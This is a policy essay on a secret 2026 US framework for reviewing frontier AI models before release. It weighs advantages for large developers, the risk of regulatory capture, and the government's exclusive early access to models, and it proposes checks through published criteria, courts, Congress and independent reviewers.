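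### Do the rules favour large developers?

Licensing tends to favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of any size. Suppose secure storage, logs and staff for a review cost $5 million. That is less than 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million.

In this case many smaller developers will probably avoid the cost, because their models are not advanced enough to fall under the framework. But they don't know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read them. A small developer approaching the frontier cannot budget for security or set a launch date based on rules it has never seen. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, it might even have to decide whether to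 join the framework without knowing the terms.

Yet in June the restrictions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers. The framework also exempts open-weight models, so their developers can publish immediately while a closed competitor waits up to 30 days. Chinese developers have no reason to take part. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, complained that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. The secrecy helps large American developers of closed models compete with small ones, and the exemption for open models helps competitors of both.

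### Who influences whom

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. There are some signs of it here. White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans in the spring, and the same three companies commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI also published its own plan for federal oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan as having Congress write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law, prevent states from making their own, and strengthen CAISI. Companies would still have the duties in those laws, but they would answer to fewer independent governments.

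Officials need advice from people who understand the models, though, so consulting the companies is not the same as regulatory capture. The companies also failed to get much of what they wanted. Some in the industry had asked for a 14-day limit, but the limit was set at 30 days, and OpenAI had to postpone a general launch.

The government has at least as much influence over the companies. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said developers take part to stay in the government's "good graces". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if a developer needs only the government's permission to earn revenue, officials can extract concessions, which might serve the public at first and later restrict speech. The promises Anthropic published in June are harmless, since they mostly concern testing and security. But Anthropic and the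 government negotiated in private, so the public can't know whether there were other promises.

Companies could also use oversight to harm their competitors. Amazon's private report was enough to get Anthropic's product removed from the market. Amazon is unlikely to have intended sabotage, because it had a large stake in Anthropic's success, but a direct competitor could send officials a similar report. Without a public standard of evidence, the accused developer would find it hard to defend itself.

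### The government as first user

Officials who test models before release are also among the first people able to use them. The average number of models under review at any time is

(covered models per year) × (days of review) / 365

If three developers each submitted six models a year for 30 days, the government would have an average of 18 × 30 / 365, or about 1.5, unreleased models at a time. If the releases were spread evenly, it would always have at least one model that no outside customer could use, and that courts, legislators and opposition parties would not have. Forethought counts this kind of exclusive access among the dangers of advanced AI. This form is mild because each developer would also have its own model, and the next public release would soon end the advantage.

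The power officials gain during those 30 days depends on what they may do with a model. The order calls for rules on how officials use the model, but the administration has not published them. Reviewers gain little power if they may only run safety tests. If the NSA may also use the model to search foreign networks for flaws, it gets a month's head start and a reason of its own to classify more models as covered.

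The Center for American Progress describes two worse hypothetical cases. Before an election, a president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He could also delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. If the list of partners is secret, such abuse could go unnoticed, so the absence of known cases is not very reassuring.

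### Overseeing the overseers

*Published criteria* would be the easiest safeguard to adopt. The government could announce what level of hacking skill triggers a review, how long a review may last and what a developer must do to pass, and keep only the test questions secret. In 2026 it published the outline of a procedure but not the threshold, the framework or the partners' names. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless treats the planned benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need.

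Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a public scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic could have disputed a particular score instead of an unexplained order. But the companies it would bind are writing it, so the government would need to check that it isn't too lenient.

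*Courts* played almost no part in 2026, apart from the lawsuit over the framework documents. They would also have been too slow. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, while Anthropic's separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a security risk was still unresolved in late June. Congress could solve this by making any restriction expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it.

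The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Court review is possible even when the evidence is secret, since a special American court has handled classified surveillance requests since 1978. But that court usually hears only the government's side and approves most requests. A court for AI restrictions would be a better check if it also heard from the developer.

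*Legislators* asked questions in 2026 but had no formal role. "No law. No process. No oversight," Representative Lori Trahan said of the June restrictions. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian agency would have less reason than the NSA to want a model for its own operations, but it would still answer to the president unless Congress made it independent.

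Having several overseers protects against abuse only if they can disagree. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that three reviewers decide independently, and that each has a 30% chance of supporting a politically motivated restriction and a 90% chance of supporting a justified one.

| Who must agree | Chance that an abusive restriction passes | Chance that a justified restriction passes |
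|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Two of the three | 22% | 97% |
| All three | 3% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three to agree allows less abuse than relying on one, and it also blocks fewer needed restrictions. Requiring all three almost eliminates abuse but would also block about a quarter of needed restrictions. If all three take orders from the same president, their votes count as one, so the result is the same as relying on one (the first row), whatever the formal rule.

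The 2026 arrangements were close to that. Officials from several agencies take part in reviews, but none is independent of the White House. Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who were independent of the president, had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but they had no say in the directive. In September the White House interrupted the institute's early access to new models.

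*Sharing capability among rival institutions* would reduce the advantage that any one of them gets from a new model. Glasswing came closest, because its partners included competitors such as Microsoft and Google as well as organisations in many countries. But Anthropic chose them to repair software rather than to check one another's power. The June order also encourages access for rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities, and state and local authorities. Of these, only state governments have much ability to resist a president, and the order makes their access depend on federal officials.

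Congress could require that designated staff from both parties and the courts get each covered model on the same day as the executive branch. They could then check officials' claims about what the model can do, and no party would have sole use of it during the review. To limit leaks, the law would have to limit how many people have access and hold them to the same security rules as the reviewers. The remaining risk of a leak seems acceptable for an ordinary covered model, which the developer plans to give to outside partners within 30 days anyway. It would be harder to accept for a model so dangerous that the developer had no plans to release it, though such a model would also give its few users the greatest advantage.
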